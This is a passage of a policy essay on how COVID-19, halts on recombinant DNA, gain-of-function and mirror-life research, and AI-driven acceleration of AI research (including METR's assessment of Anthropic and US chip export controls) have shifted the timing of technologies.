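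Without mRNA technology, the crisis might still have produced another vaccine quickly. At the end of December 2020, only a few weeks after Pfizer's vaccine was first authorized, China approved one from the state-owned company Sinopharm that used killed virus, a technique from the nineteenth century. Sinopharm's vaccine had less evidence behind it and protected people less well. Even so, its timing suggests that the crisis probably explains more of the record speed than mRNA does.

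The pandemic's effect on the timing of other mRNA vaccines is harder to estimate. The first mRNA vaccine approved for another disease was Moderna's vaccine against the respiratory virus RSV, in May 2024. By then the company had money, factories and extensive safety data from the pandemic. Moderna might have developed the RSV vaccine sooner if COVID-19 had not occupied it for two years, but it would also have been a much smaller company. Its most advanced vaccine before the pandemic, against cytomegalovirus, failed its final trial in 2025. It seems cautious to estimate that the pandemic brought mRNA vaccines forward by three or four years.

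### How research effort moved

Agarwal and Gaule measured how far medical research shifted towards COVID-19. They counted new clinical trials in an American registry that covers 209 countries, excluding studies of drugs already on sale. For 75 other diseases, they compared the number of trials with the potential market, which they measured by deaths, giving more weight to deaths in richer countries. A 1 percent larger market was associated with only 0.43 percent more trials, so a disease with ten times the market would be expected to have about 2.7 times as many trials.

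They then estimated how many trials COVID-19 would have attracted if it had followed the same pattern. Assuming that 70 percent of the world would eventually catch it and that between 0.1 and 1 percent of those infected would die, they predicted between 74 and 202 trials. In 2020, 1,433 trials started, which was 7 to 20 times as many.

The newness of COVID-19 may explain part of the gap, since researchers had plenty of untested ideas. The market estimate also leaves out the cost of lockdowns, on the grounds that drug companies could not expect to recover it. But universities, hospitals and other public bodies ran about 70 percent of the COVID-19 trials, and the governments that fund many of them had good reason to care about that cost.

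COVID-19 trials seem to have displaced few trials for other diseases. In April 2020, nearly half of all new trials worldwide were for COVID-19, but the total number of trials started that year rose by 38 percent. For the average other disease, the number of new trials fell by only 5 percent between April and December, compared with the same months of 2019. According to Agarwal's later summary, trials for other diseases fell by less than 2 percent over the whole year.

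A count of trials reflects the amount of research effort but is a poor measure of its quality. Many COVID-19 trials tested existing drugs on too few patients to produce conclusive results. A single British trial, which recruited over 11,500 patients in its first few months, established that the cheap steroid dexamethasone cut deaths among patients on ventilators by up to a third. The count also omits interruptions, so a cancer trial that began in 2019 and stopped admitting patients in March 2020 does not appear as a loss.

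### Lost hours and missing projects

Surveys of scientists give a better picture of the disruption. For *Quantifying the Immediate Effects of the COVID-19 Pandemic on Scientists*, Myers, Tham and colleagues (2020) surveyed researchers in the United States and Europe in April 2020. They wrote to 400,000 addresses and received full answers from 4,535 people who led their own research. The respondents' average working week had fallen from 61.4 hours to 54.4. Their research time had fallen by 24.4 percent, much more than their time spent on teaching or applying for grants.

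Research time fell most in fields that depend on laboratories. Biologists and chemists reported 30 to 40 percent less of it, while mathematicians, computer scientists and economists reported the smallest declines. Having a child under five was associated with a further drop of about 16 percentage points. But about a fifth of the scientists reported spending more time on research than before the pandemic. Only about one in ninety of the addresses contacted yielded a usable response, so scientists whose research was strongly affected may be overrepresented.

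Scientists' working hours had mostly recovered by January 2021, when Gao, Yin and colleagues repeated the survey for *Potentially long-lasting effects of the pandemic on scientists* (2021), bringing the total to 6,982 respondents. Scientists were working 2.2 hours a week less than before the pandemic, compared with 7.1 hours less in April 2020.

New projects recovered less well. The share of scientists who started no new projects rose from about 9 percent in 2019 to 27 percent in 2020. About a third of the respondents had worked on COVID-19, and they started nearly as many projects as usual. The others started 36 percent fewer, or roughly two each instead of the usual three. Their publications fell by only 9 percent, probably because they were finishing earlier work. Unlike the loss of hours, the fall in new projects was about the same in most fields, so closed laboratories cannot fully explain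 it. Gao and colleagues suspect that scientists missed the meetings and chance conversations from which new projects often come.

A 36 percent fall over one year equals a little over four months of new projects. If scientists returned to their usual pace in 2021, those fields may have been left a few months behind, or less if the missing projects were the least promising ones. The delay could be longer if the lost year also broke up teams or drove young researchers out of science. The second survey took place too early to show how long the delay would be.

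Evidence on interrupted clinical research is mostly anecdotal. In *The initial impact of the SARS‐CoV‐2 pandemic on epilepsy research*, an Italian researcher describes a laboratory that closed for eight weeks. An Egyptian researcher could not recruit patients because few were coming to hospital, and an American researcher had to treat COVID-19 patients instead of doing research. *Impact of the COVID-19 Pandemic on Cancer Researchers in 2020* cites a survey at a large British institute, where scientists expected their own work to be delayed by six months. They expected a longer delay, of almost a year and a half, for major advances for patients, because each project depends on others.

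Those forecasts were made in the middle of the pandemic by people who needed money to restart their work, and they could not account for the vaccines' effect on cancer research. Elizabeth Jaffee, a cancer researcher at Johns Hopkins University, says the COVID-19 vaccines gave her field a safe and reliable way to make vaccines against tumours. Researchers presented more than 130 studies of such efforts at a single cancer meeting in 2026, as Steenhuysen (2026) reports in *Cancer vaccines based on mRNA advance, despite US cuts*. The pandemic probably sped up the development of tumour vaccines by years, although it delayed many other cancer projects by months.

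### The political reaction against mRNA

The success of the vaccines tied mRNA to the bitter American argument over the government's handling of the pandemic. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime vaccine critic, became health secretary in February 2025. In March, researchers said officials at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, had urged them to remove mentions of mRNA vaccines from grant applications. In May, Kennedy's department cancelled a $766 million contract with Moderna for vaccines against bird flu and other diseases.

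On 5 August 2025 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) announced that it was winding down mRNA vaccine development at BARDA, its agency for emergency medicines. HHS said the decision affected 22 projects worth nearly $500 million and that BARDA would start no new mRNA projects. A few projects in their final stages could continue.

Both figures include contracts HHS ended, contracts it trimmed and proposals it rejected before awarding any money, so the $500 million did not all come out of work in progress. Science News' *mRNA vaccines hold promise for many diseases* reports that some of the projects seem to have already finished or to have had nothing to do with mRNA. One company on the list, Tiba Biotech, said its project did not involve an mRNA product. HHS would not provide a complete list.

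Kennedy's stated reason was that mRNA vaccines fail to protect effectively against infections such as COVID-19 and flu. Their protection against infection does fade within months, and new variants weaken it, but protection against severe illness lasts longer. Exactly a year after the announcement, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which is part of the same department, approved Moderna's mRNA flu vaccine for people aged 50 and over. According to Consultant360's *FDA Approval*, the main trial enrolled 40,805 people in 11 countries. For those aged 65 and over, the FDA based its approval on immune responses, and Moderna still has to confirm that the vaccine prevents illness.

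The approval does not seem to reflect a change of policy. The FDA had at first refused to review the vaccine. Jeff Coller, an RNA biologist at Johns Hopkins, said in Live Science's *The FDA approved a new mRNA vaccine* that he saw no shift in the administration's position. Moderna's chief executive said in January 2026 that the company would not invest in new late-stage vaccine trials because it could not earn a return without the American market. An international partnership has given Moderna $54 million for its bird flu vaccine, about 7 percent of the value of the cancelled contract.

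The NIH still had 178 active grants for RNA vaccine research, worth $1.65 billion over their lifetimes, according to an analysis described in Healthcare Purchasing News's *Scope of RNA Vaccine Federal Funding Delineated in New Analysis* (2026). But Live Science reports that the NIH has ended some grants for mRNA treatments other than vaccines against infections, including work on cancer and Alzheimer's disease. Weissman told Undark, for *Under Trump, mRNA Skepticism Threatens a Promising Technology* (2026), that China now far outspends the United States on mRNA, though Undark judges that China is still behind in the technology.

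The cuts are shifting mRNA research towards cancer vaccines, which have paying customers and attract private investment. Moderna is moving its own money towards them. Vaccines against viruses that have not yet caused a pandemic have almost no customers except governments, so private investors are least likely to replace the lost funding for this work, which matters most for catastrophic risk.

Even so, the reaction has probably not cancelled the pandemic's effect. Many of the projects that Kennedy ended existed only because of COVID-19, and without the pandemic there might still have been no approved mRNA vaccine in 2024. The factories, the trained staff and the safety records from billions of doses still exist, although staff leave and factories close without funding.

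### What changed for later biological risk

Researchers have measured how fast the vaccines arrived, how many trials started and how much time scientists lost, but not whether the pandemic made a later biological catastrophe more or less likely. The arguments on each side of that question depend largely on guesses.

Faster vaccines are the clearest gain. Rick Bright, who ran BARDA during Trump's first term, told The Dispatch that mRNA is like a missile defence system for biology, because the countries that have it can respond sooner to an engineered pathogen. The comparison is generous, because designing the COVID-19 vaccine took days but testing it and making enough took most of a year, and a more lethal virus could do enormous damage in that time. Researchers can shorten the wait by preparing vaccines in advance for the most likely threats. The American cuts interrupted this work. The cancelled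 projects included one against H5N1 bird flu, according to Scientific American.

The size of the gain depends on how long the technology stays ahead of where it would otherwise have been. If the chance of another pandemic on this scale is 2 percent a year, and COVID-19 brought mRNA vaccines forward by four years, there was about an 8 percent chance of a second pandemic during the years when the world had these vaccines only because of COVID-19. No such pandemic occurred in those years, roughly 2021 to 2024. The remaining benefit is that mRNA vaccines are better, cheaper and quicker to make today than they would have been, and that lead shrinks if development stalls.

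Many health agencies also began testing sewage for the virus, and laboratories around the world shared more than 15 million of its genomes, far more than for any earlier pathogen. These surveillance systems track known viruses well, but they have a much shorter record of spotting unknown ones, and they need steady funding. Leaders of the NIH's infectious disease institute have since ordered staff to remove the terms "biodefense" and "pandemic preparedness" from its website, as CIDRAP reports in *NIAID staffers ordered to remove biodefense, pandemic preparedness language on website*.

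Several governments responded to the pandemic by planning new laboratories for the most dangerous pathogens. Such laboratories help to identify an outbreak quickly, but a pathogen could also escape from one. Estimating the added risk would require accident rates, and many laboratories do not publish their accidents. The suspicion that COVID-19 itself began in a laboratory, which remains unproven, has increased pressure to restrict pathogen research.

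The pandemic also spread technical knowledge. Within weeks of the genome's publication, virologists in Switzerland had used it to build live virus from synthetic DNA. They wanted to let laboratories study the virus without waiting for samples from patients, but the same methods could recreate other dangerous viruses. Experience in making mRNA vaccines is much less worrying, because the product cannot spread from person to person. The pandemic also showed anyone who wanted to cause harm how badly a fairly mild pathogen could disrupt the world, though it is unknown whether this has encouraged anyone.

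Public distrust is better documented. In the United States, the share of children starting school with both doses of the measles vaccine fell from about 95 percent in 2019–20 to 92.5 percent in 2024–25. The pandemic is probably one of several causes, since some parents were already refusing vaccines and others missed appointments during the lockdowns. A fall of this size is enough to let measles spread in some places. But it is weak evidence of how many people would accept a new vaccine during a far deadlier pandemic, when the danger of refusing it would be easier to see.

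## Halts in biology: recombinant DNA, pathogen research and mirror life

The pandemic disrupted research by accident, but scientists and governments have also stopped parts of biology on purpose, for fear of disasters that had not happened. These halts came in 1974 for recombinant DNA, in 2014 and again in 2025 for research that makes pathogens more dangerous, and after a warning in December 2024 for mirror life, meaning organisms built from mirror-image molecules. Laboratories could already do the experiments that caused alarm in the first two fields, but nobody can yet build a mirror organism.

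### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria. According to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*, most of these researchers were biochemists, who had less experience than microbiologists in handling dangerous organisms. They worried that a common gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus, for example, might escape and infect people.

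On 26 July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences published a letter asking scientists everywhere to stop two kinds of experiment. *Trust in Science* describes the first as giving bacteria new antibiotic resistance or toxin genes, and the second as combining the DNA of animal viruses with DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The committee said that nobody should undertake work with other animal DNA lightly, but did not ask for a halt to it. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* recounts that Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had developed the basic method, also signed the letter.

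The halt lasted seven months in its original form. In February 1975, scientists met with lawyers, physicians and journalists at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed to let most of the work resume under precautions that matched the estimated risk, but kept a few experiments off limits. The historian Luis Campos calls the meeting, which has a reputation as a model of scientific self-government, "incredibly messy and human". In *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026), he says the participants started drafting guidelines only after the lawyers mentioned liability. The NIH issued binding rules for the research it funded in June 1976.

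No one is known to have broken the 1974 halt. Few laboratories could do the work, and their leaders had helped to call the halt and expected it to end soon. The rules that followed probably delayed more research than the halt did. In 1978, Walter Gilbert's team at Harvard had to take its work on the human insulin gene to a British military laboratory, because the NIH required the highest level of containment for it. Genentech was first to produce human insulin in bacteria, using a gene its partners had made chemically, which the rules did not cover. Human insulin from bacteria was on sale by 1983, so the halt and the rules together can't have delayed the first important product by more than a few years.

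The NIH began relaxing the rules in 1979, partly because researchers had tested one of the original fears. They fed mice bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse tumour virus, and the mice did not become infected. Within a few years, most recombinant DNA experiments needed little or no special review. In August 2026, the NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing what remains of the rules with a policy that would cover all biohazards but reduce paperwork for low-risk research.

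### Research that makes pathogens more dangerous

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities. The dispute is about the small part that makes pathogens more transmissible or harmful, usually to learn which natural strains might cause a pandemic. This work became publicly controversial in 2011, when two teams announced that they had made H5N1 bird flu able to pass between mammals. As Yandell reports in *Regulating Dangerous Research*, H5N1 researchers voluntarily stopped such work until January 2013. The pause was planned for 60 days but lasted a year.

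The US government imposed the next halt in October 2014. After several safety failures at federal laboratories, the White House stopped new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, and asked researchers who already had funding to pause. The NIH counted 21 affected projects and let ten continue, five on influenza and five on MERS, after deciding that they were safe enough or too important to stop. The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department began reviewing such projects before funding them. It reviewed only a handful in the following years.

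COVID-19 renewed pressure for tighter control. In May 2024, the Biden administration announced rules that would send more studies to special review, though the rules were narrower than an earlier proposal (*White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies*, Science, 2024). The government still had no direct control over privately funded research (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024), but universities that took federal money for life sciences were supposed to apply similar oversight to their privately funded projects.

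Those rules were due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and gave the White House science office 120 days to write a stricter policy. The office missed the deadline, as Reason (2025) reported that September, and the policy appeared on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late.

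*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaces review with a ban on federal funding for seven kinds of work, including making an agent more harmful, more transmissible or more resistant to treatment. Proposals that might fall into these categories go to a new independent board. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal life sciences money for up to five years. The ban does not cover most purely computational research or privately funded work, and restricting the latter would require a new law.

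The scope of the ban is hard to determine. Earlier policies relied largely on lists of pathogens, but this one applies to almost any microbe that can harm a living thing. It covers the work only if it "could result in significant negative societal consequences", which can include a surge in hospital admissions or a loss of trade. According to a footnote, the benefits for new medicines should be weighed against these consequences. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter controls, says in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* that officials could apply the policy in ways that range "from too permissive to too restrictive".

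The 2025 suspension continues until the board is in place and agencies publish their guidance, which was due in mid-November 2026. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report, says that 40 projects were still suspended in September 2026. About half were on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is usually treatable, and some were antibody studies with no direct connection to strengthening a pathogen. If that is right, the halt has stopped a good deal of research that was unlikely to start a pandemic.

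Researchers who depend on federal grants had little choice but to comply with either halt. Nobody knows how much work they moved abroad or continued with private money. The 2014 pause delayed the 11 projects without exemptions by up to three years. It has not been shown to have prevented an accident or delayed a vaccine, and either effect would be hard to detect with so few projects.

### The warning about mirror life

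Many biological molecules come in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of hands. Life on Earth builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed components. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. It could not evolve from existing life, because all of these molecules would have to reverse at once, but people might eventually build one.

For years, making mirror bacteria seemed an attractive project. In 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest ambitious research for the US National Science Foundation, and mirror bacteria were among their favourite ideas. The foundation gave $4 million to a group that wanted to make them. Chinese and European funders supported related work. John Glass, a synthetic biologist who was at the meeting, told Ornes that no immunologist or infectious disease specialist had attended.

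The warning about mirror cells came from outside the field, from Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT who began studying the danger with money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks. In February 2022 he described it to David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, hoping that Relman would find a mistake. Relman consulted other specialists, and none of them found one. A larger group, including some who had worked towards making mirror cells, then spent months trying to disprove that such cells would threaten humanity.

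Adamala, Agashe and 36 other scientists published *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life* in Science in December 2024, with a 299-page technical report. They argue that immune systems recognize invaders largely by molecular shape and might fail to respond to mirror bacteria, whose molecules are reversed. The viruses and other predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not affect mirror bacteria either. The scientists could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. They did not think that laboratory containment or weaknesses built into the bacteria would be enough protection, because accidents happen and someone else could later remove the weaknesses.

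"Confronting risks of mirror life", published in *Science* in December 2024, recommended that nobody do research aimed at creating mirror bacteria and that funders refuse to support it. It estimated that the ability to create them was at least a decade away. In February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers met at Asilomar, fifty years after the recombinant DNA meeting there, and signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. Meetings followed in Paris in June and in Manchester in September, and the US National Academies held a workshop.

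Two of the scientists behind the warning wrote in Think Global Health that, as far as they knew, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that earlier projects have shrunk or ended. Several American funders, including the Sloan Foundation, have said they will not support such work. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium, but *Danger in the mirror* reported no sign, as of February 2026, that the major scientific bodies were adopting one. Britain's main research funder had only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse.

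The American policy of July 2026 goes further and bans federal funding for creating mirror organisms. The ban is in a footnote to the first of the seven prohibited categories. It is a condition on grants, so a private company could still legally try to make a mirror organism in the United States.

### Stopping one line of work and continuing the rest

The proposed halt on mirror life is the clearest attempt so far to change the order in which biological technologies arrive. Adamala and colleagues want to stop work towards mirror bacteria before anyone can make them, while letting chemists continue making mirror molecules and biologists continue trying to build ordinary cells from non-living parts. Mirror molecules could make good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, and unlike mirror bacteria, they can't reproduce. Scientists could also study how immune systems react to mirror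 molecules, and develop ways to detect mirror bacteria, without making the bacteria.

Neither of the earlier halts had this advantage. Berg's committee was responding to experiments that people could do that summer, and laboratories had already strengthened flu viruses when the 2014 pause began. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) compares mirror life with nuclear weapons, which gave their owners a military advantage and already existed when experts began to warn about them. Mirror bacteria do not exist and seem to have few uses, so scientists who agree to the halt give up very little. The WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) points out that chemical methods could probably supply enough mirror molecules for medicine.

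The permitted work, however, also makes mirror bacteria easier to create. If biologists learn to assemble an ordinary bacterium from synthetic parts, and chemists learn to make mirror versions of all the parts, combining the two may not take long. Bostrom calls this problem technology coupling, and it also produces a kind of overhang. According to BBC Science Focus, the UN's scientific advisory board warned in March 2026 that continued progress could make mirror life cheaper and simpler to create, so that more people might attempt it.

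Adamala and colleagues therefore want extra barriers along the way. They would prevent anyone from making a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins, and would consider monitoring purchases of some ingredients. The most disputed barrier concerns the mirror ribosome, a reversed version of the machine that cells use to make proteins. Adamala considers it a natural place to stop because the steps after it would be fairly straightforward.

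Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, has been trying to build a simplified mirror ribosome since 2016. Zhu (2025) argues that the ribosome would greatly speed up drug discovery and that his version could make only short proteins. His group needed nearly four years to make one mirror protein fragment of about 470 amino acids, and a cell has hundreds or thousands of components, many of them poorly understood. He compares a ban on basic research at this stage to banning alternating current long before anyone had electrified a city.

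Zhu proposes waiting instead for a checkpoint, when someone first assembles an ordinary self-replicating cell from biological parts. Governments would still have time to act then, because building a mirror version from scratch would be much harder. How much time they would have depends on how far mirror chemistry had advanced. It might be short if laboratories already had good mirror ribosomes, yet Zhu wants to keep developing them. One could accept both the checkpoint and this research by agreeing now on what will happen at the checkpoint, so that the time is not spent negotiating.

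Other critics doubt the danger itself. Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas, argues in Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that mirror bacteria would compete poorly with ordinary ones. The American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) reports that another critic, D. Perrin, thought the warning gave too little weight to existing drugs and the immune system's capacity to respond. Some natural sugars on cell surfaces occur in both left- and right-handed forms, and immune systems can recognize both.

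Early computer simulations suggest that few existing antibiotics would work on mirror bacteria, which weakens Perrin's point about drugs. The immune question is less settled, and experiments with harmless mirror molecules could partly answer it. Since the halt sacrifices so little, it makes sense to keep it while researchers do those experiments. This is a much stronger argument for banning the creation of mirror organisms than for banning mirror ribosomes, which might have medical value.

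### How long people keep to a halt

A common objection to moratoria is that careful scientists obey them and careless or malicious ones do not. The record partly supports this. In March 2015, Berg and others who had been at Asilomar joined a call for scientists not to alter the genes of human embryos intended for pregnancy. In November 2018, the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had altered as embryos. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

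States have broken formal agreements too. The Biological Weapons Convention came into force a month after the first Asilomar meeting (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*). The Soviet Union was a founding member of the treaty, which had no inspectors, and secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history for at least the next fifteen years.

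The halts that held were mostly short. Suppose 20 groups could break a halt and each has a 0.5 percent chance of doing so in any year. The chance that all of them comply for T years is (1 − 0.005)^(20T). That is 94 percent over seven months, the length of Berg's moratorium, but 5 percent over thirty years. The success of the 1974 moratorium is therefore weak evidence that a ban on mirror life would last for decades, even if today's scientists are just as conscientious.

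Laws, funding rules and inspections could make violations rarer. If they reduced each group's yearly chance of a violation to 0.025 percent, the chance of thirty years without one would rise to 86 percent. The number of capable groups matters just as much, and will grow if the technology gets cheaper. A violation is also more serious in some fields than in others. He Jiankui's experiment put a few children at risk, whereas a single escaped mirror bacterium could cause a catastrophe.

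The best reply to the objection is that careful scientists are sometimes the only people who can create the danger. A terrorist group cannot build a mirror bacterium today, and if the leading laboratories never develop the methods, it will have nothing to copy. This reply is much weaker for gain-of-function research, because many laboratories around the world already have the skills. An American ban on funding that research mainly reduces the number of places where an accident could happen.

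### Delayed defences

Another objection is that halts delay vaccines, drugs and ways of spotting outbreaks. The American Society for Microbiology says the 2026 policy will impede the response to future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Allen Segal, the society's chief strategy officer, would rather the government spent money on safer laboratories and training.

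The policy exempts essential medical products, and it lets officials ask for a review within 30 days in an emergency or when national security is at stake. Such an exemption helps once a threat is obvious, but preparation has to happen earlier, when scientists cannot always tell whether a study will lead to a vaccine. The suspended tuberculosis projects suggest that officials also find this hard to judge.

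None of the main discoveries behind the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 required anyone to make a virus more dangerous. This suggests that a halt limited to the riskiest experiments would do little to hold back vaccine development, while a broad or vague halt could hold it back considerably. But this is only one case, and experiments on transmissibility may be more useful for choosing which flu strains to watch.

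The objection is weaker for mirror life, because there is no outbreak to prepare for unless someone creates the organism. Zhu thinks continued research might produce enzymes that could detect and destroy mirror organisms. Adamala and colleagues support work on countermeasures if it avoids dangerous precursors, but they doubt anyone could protect whole ecosystems. If they are right, waiting for a full defence before creating mirror life would mean waiting indefinitely.

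### Publicity

A public call for a halt also draws attention to what is dangerous. In a 1999 memo, Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda, wrote that his group had become aware of biological and chemical weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy such weapons were to make. Similarly, the bird flu controversy made many people aware of two experiments they would never have read about in a virology journal.

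The danger of mirror life was already public, though few people had noticed it. Chemists at Purdue University pointed it out in 1992, and a magazine article in 2010 described a mirror microbe that could wipe out life as we know it. Keeping quiet would also have been risky, since funders were paying for the work and scientists in neighbouring fields did not know how far the others had got. Some of the people most likely to build a mirror bacterium changed their minds only after someone explained the danger to them.

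Publicity is safer for mirror life than for bird flu because anyone inspired by the 2024 warning to build a mirror bacterium would still face at least a decade of expensive research that nobody knows how to complete. Governments have no such delay to rely on when many laboratories can already make a pathogen, so the case for warning them privately first is stronger. Even so, Relman and his colleagues privately briefed the White House, defence officials and several other governments before they published.

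## AI in 2025 and 2026: acceleration, export controls and pauses

An AI company that slows down loses sales and perhaps its lead, since its rivals are often only months behind, whereas biologists who give up on mirror life lose little. In 2025 and 2026, AI began to speed up its own development noticeably, while American export rules and several pauses at one company slowed parts of the field. These events are still unfolding and their effect on later risk is unknown, but one can estimate how much some of them changed the pace of development.

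### AI that speeds up AI research

The best evidence of acceleration is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR concluded that Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. Their main measure combines the results of many benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI ability. Since October 2025, Anthropic's score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that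 other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models.

METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the change. It guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders can't check this guess, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". It had both commercial and safety reasons to do so, and outsiders can't tell how much each mattered.

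Anthropic was more cautious at first, saying in a public document in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in a private version of the document, the company said it was plausible that it had already passed that point. The factor matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling caused by AI. Anthropic said in an amended securities filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

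Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers by far more than a factor of two. Progress comes from more computing power and better methods. Their yearly contributions, c and m respectively, are measured as logarithms so that they add up. If c stays the same and total yearly progress doubles, methods must contribute 2(c + m) − c, which is 2 + c/m times as much as before.

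In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate that the computing power used for training grew about 4.5-fold a year, and that better methods had the effect of a further ninefold increase each year. On those figures, methods would have to improve about 2.7 times as fast to double the overall pace of progress while computing power stays on its old trend. Cotra assumes that finding better methods depends equally on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments, so labour would have to rise by the square of 2.7, or about sevenfold. Cotra raises this estimate to roughly tenfold because the easiest discoveries run out sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold gain.

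These numbers depend heavily on the doubling. If progress is only 1.4 times as fast, the same calculation gives a little under threefold before any adjustment for harder discoveries. Cotra also notes that if each gain speeds up the next, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over that period. But its evidence mostly concerns tasks with clear answers, and performance on other work is less impressive. The research group Epoch AI gave six models eleven realistic tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the models could not yet automate Epoch's work.

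This acceleration has no single starting date, so it fits the definition of a timing event less well than a war or a pause does. But it has a fairly clear counterfactual, in which a company does not use its models in its own research.

### A century of technology in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to speed up research in general, and conclude that it will probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. Human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year, and they calculate that AI's total cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times as fast as humanity's. This growth has little effect on total research effort while AI does only a small share of the work, but that share can rise quickly. If AI did 1 percent as much research as people do, and that amount grew tenfold a year, AI would do 10 percent as much as people after one year, as much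 after two, and ten times as much after three.

MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this by imagining everything since 1925 happening ten times as fast. The first atomic test would come about 200 days after the discovery of fission, and the Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, wrote that a decision within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier.

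Faster technological development would be a problem because people would still think, argue and hold elections at their old speed. If everything sped up equally, the same history would happen faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this mismatch to a century of ordinary technological change in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

AI would not speed up all technologies equally, so it could change the order in which they arrive. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the fastest progress in fields that rely on reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics, computer science and computational biology. Drug development would speed up less because it needs slow experiments. This difference could be dangerous in biology. If AI cut the time needed to design pathogens and vaccines to hours, the vaccines would still need months of trials, as those for COVID-19 did, while an attacker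 might skip testing a pathogen. Defenders may fare better in software, because a programmer can test a fix to faulty code almost immediately.

This uneven progress also limits the economists' argument that growth reduces risk, because their result assumes that everything affecting the danger speeds up together. MacAskill and Moorhouse want people to prepare early, for example by building AI tools for better collective decisions before the fastest period begins, which is a form of differential technological development. They do not say that rapid progress would be worse than ordinary progress.

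Their argument is more convincing about the direction of change than about its timing. A tenfold acceleration across all technology requires AI to do much more than write code and solve well-defined problems, and laboratories and factories have to keep up. METR's result supports the first stage of the argument, in which AI speeds up AI research, but provides little evidence about how fast progress would spread to other fields.

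### Chip controls and the Chinese lag

In October 2022 the US government restricted exports to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. It tightened the rules a year later. In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the rules, but it reversed that decision within months. In December 2025 it said it would let approved Chinese customers buy the much more powerful H200.

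The export controls aim to slow China rather than AI as a whole, so they mainly affect who gets a capability first. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. Part of that gap would exist without the controls, because American companies have spent much more. But Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money.

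Many people judge the controls by how far Chinese models trail American ones. The usual comparison uses open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because the best of them are Chinese. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the lag from the first day a publicly available closed model matched the open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. On Epoch AI's general index, the lag has averaged four months since January 2026.

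The gap is larger in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, from October 2026, found that China's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. A few months before, Britain's AI Security Institute had tested an earlier version, GLM-5.2, on 70 short tasks and on simulated attacks against whole networks. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts GLM-5.2 four months behind on the short tasks and almost seven on the network attacks.

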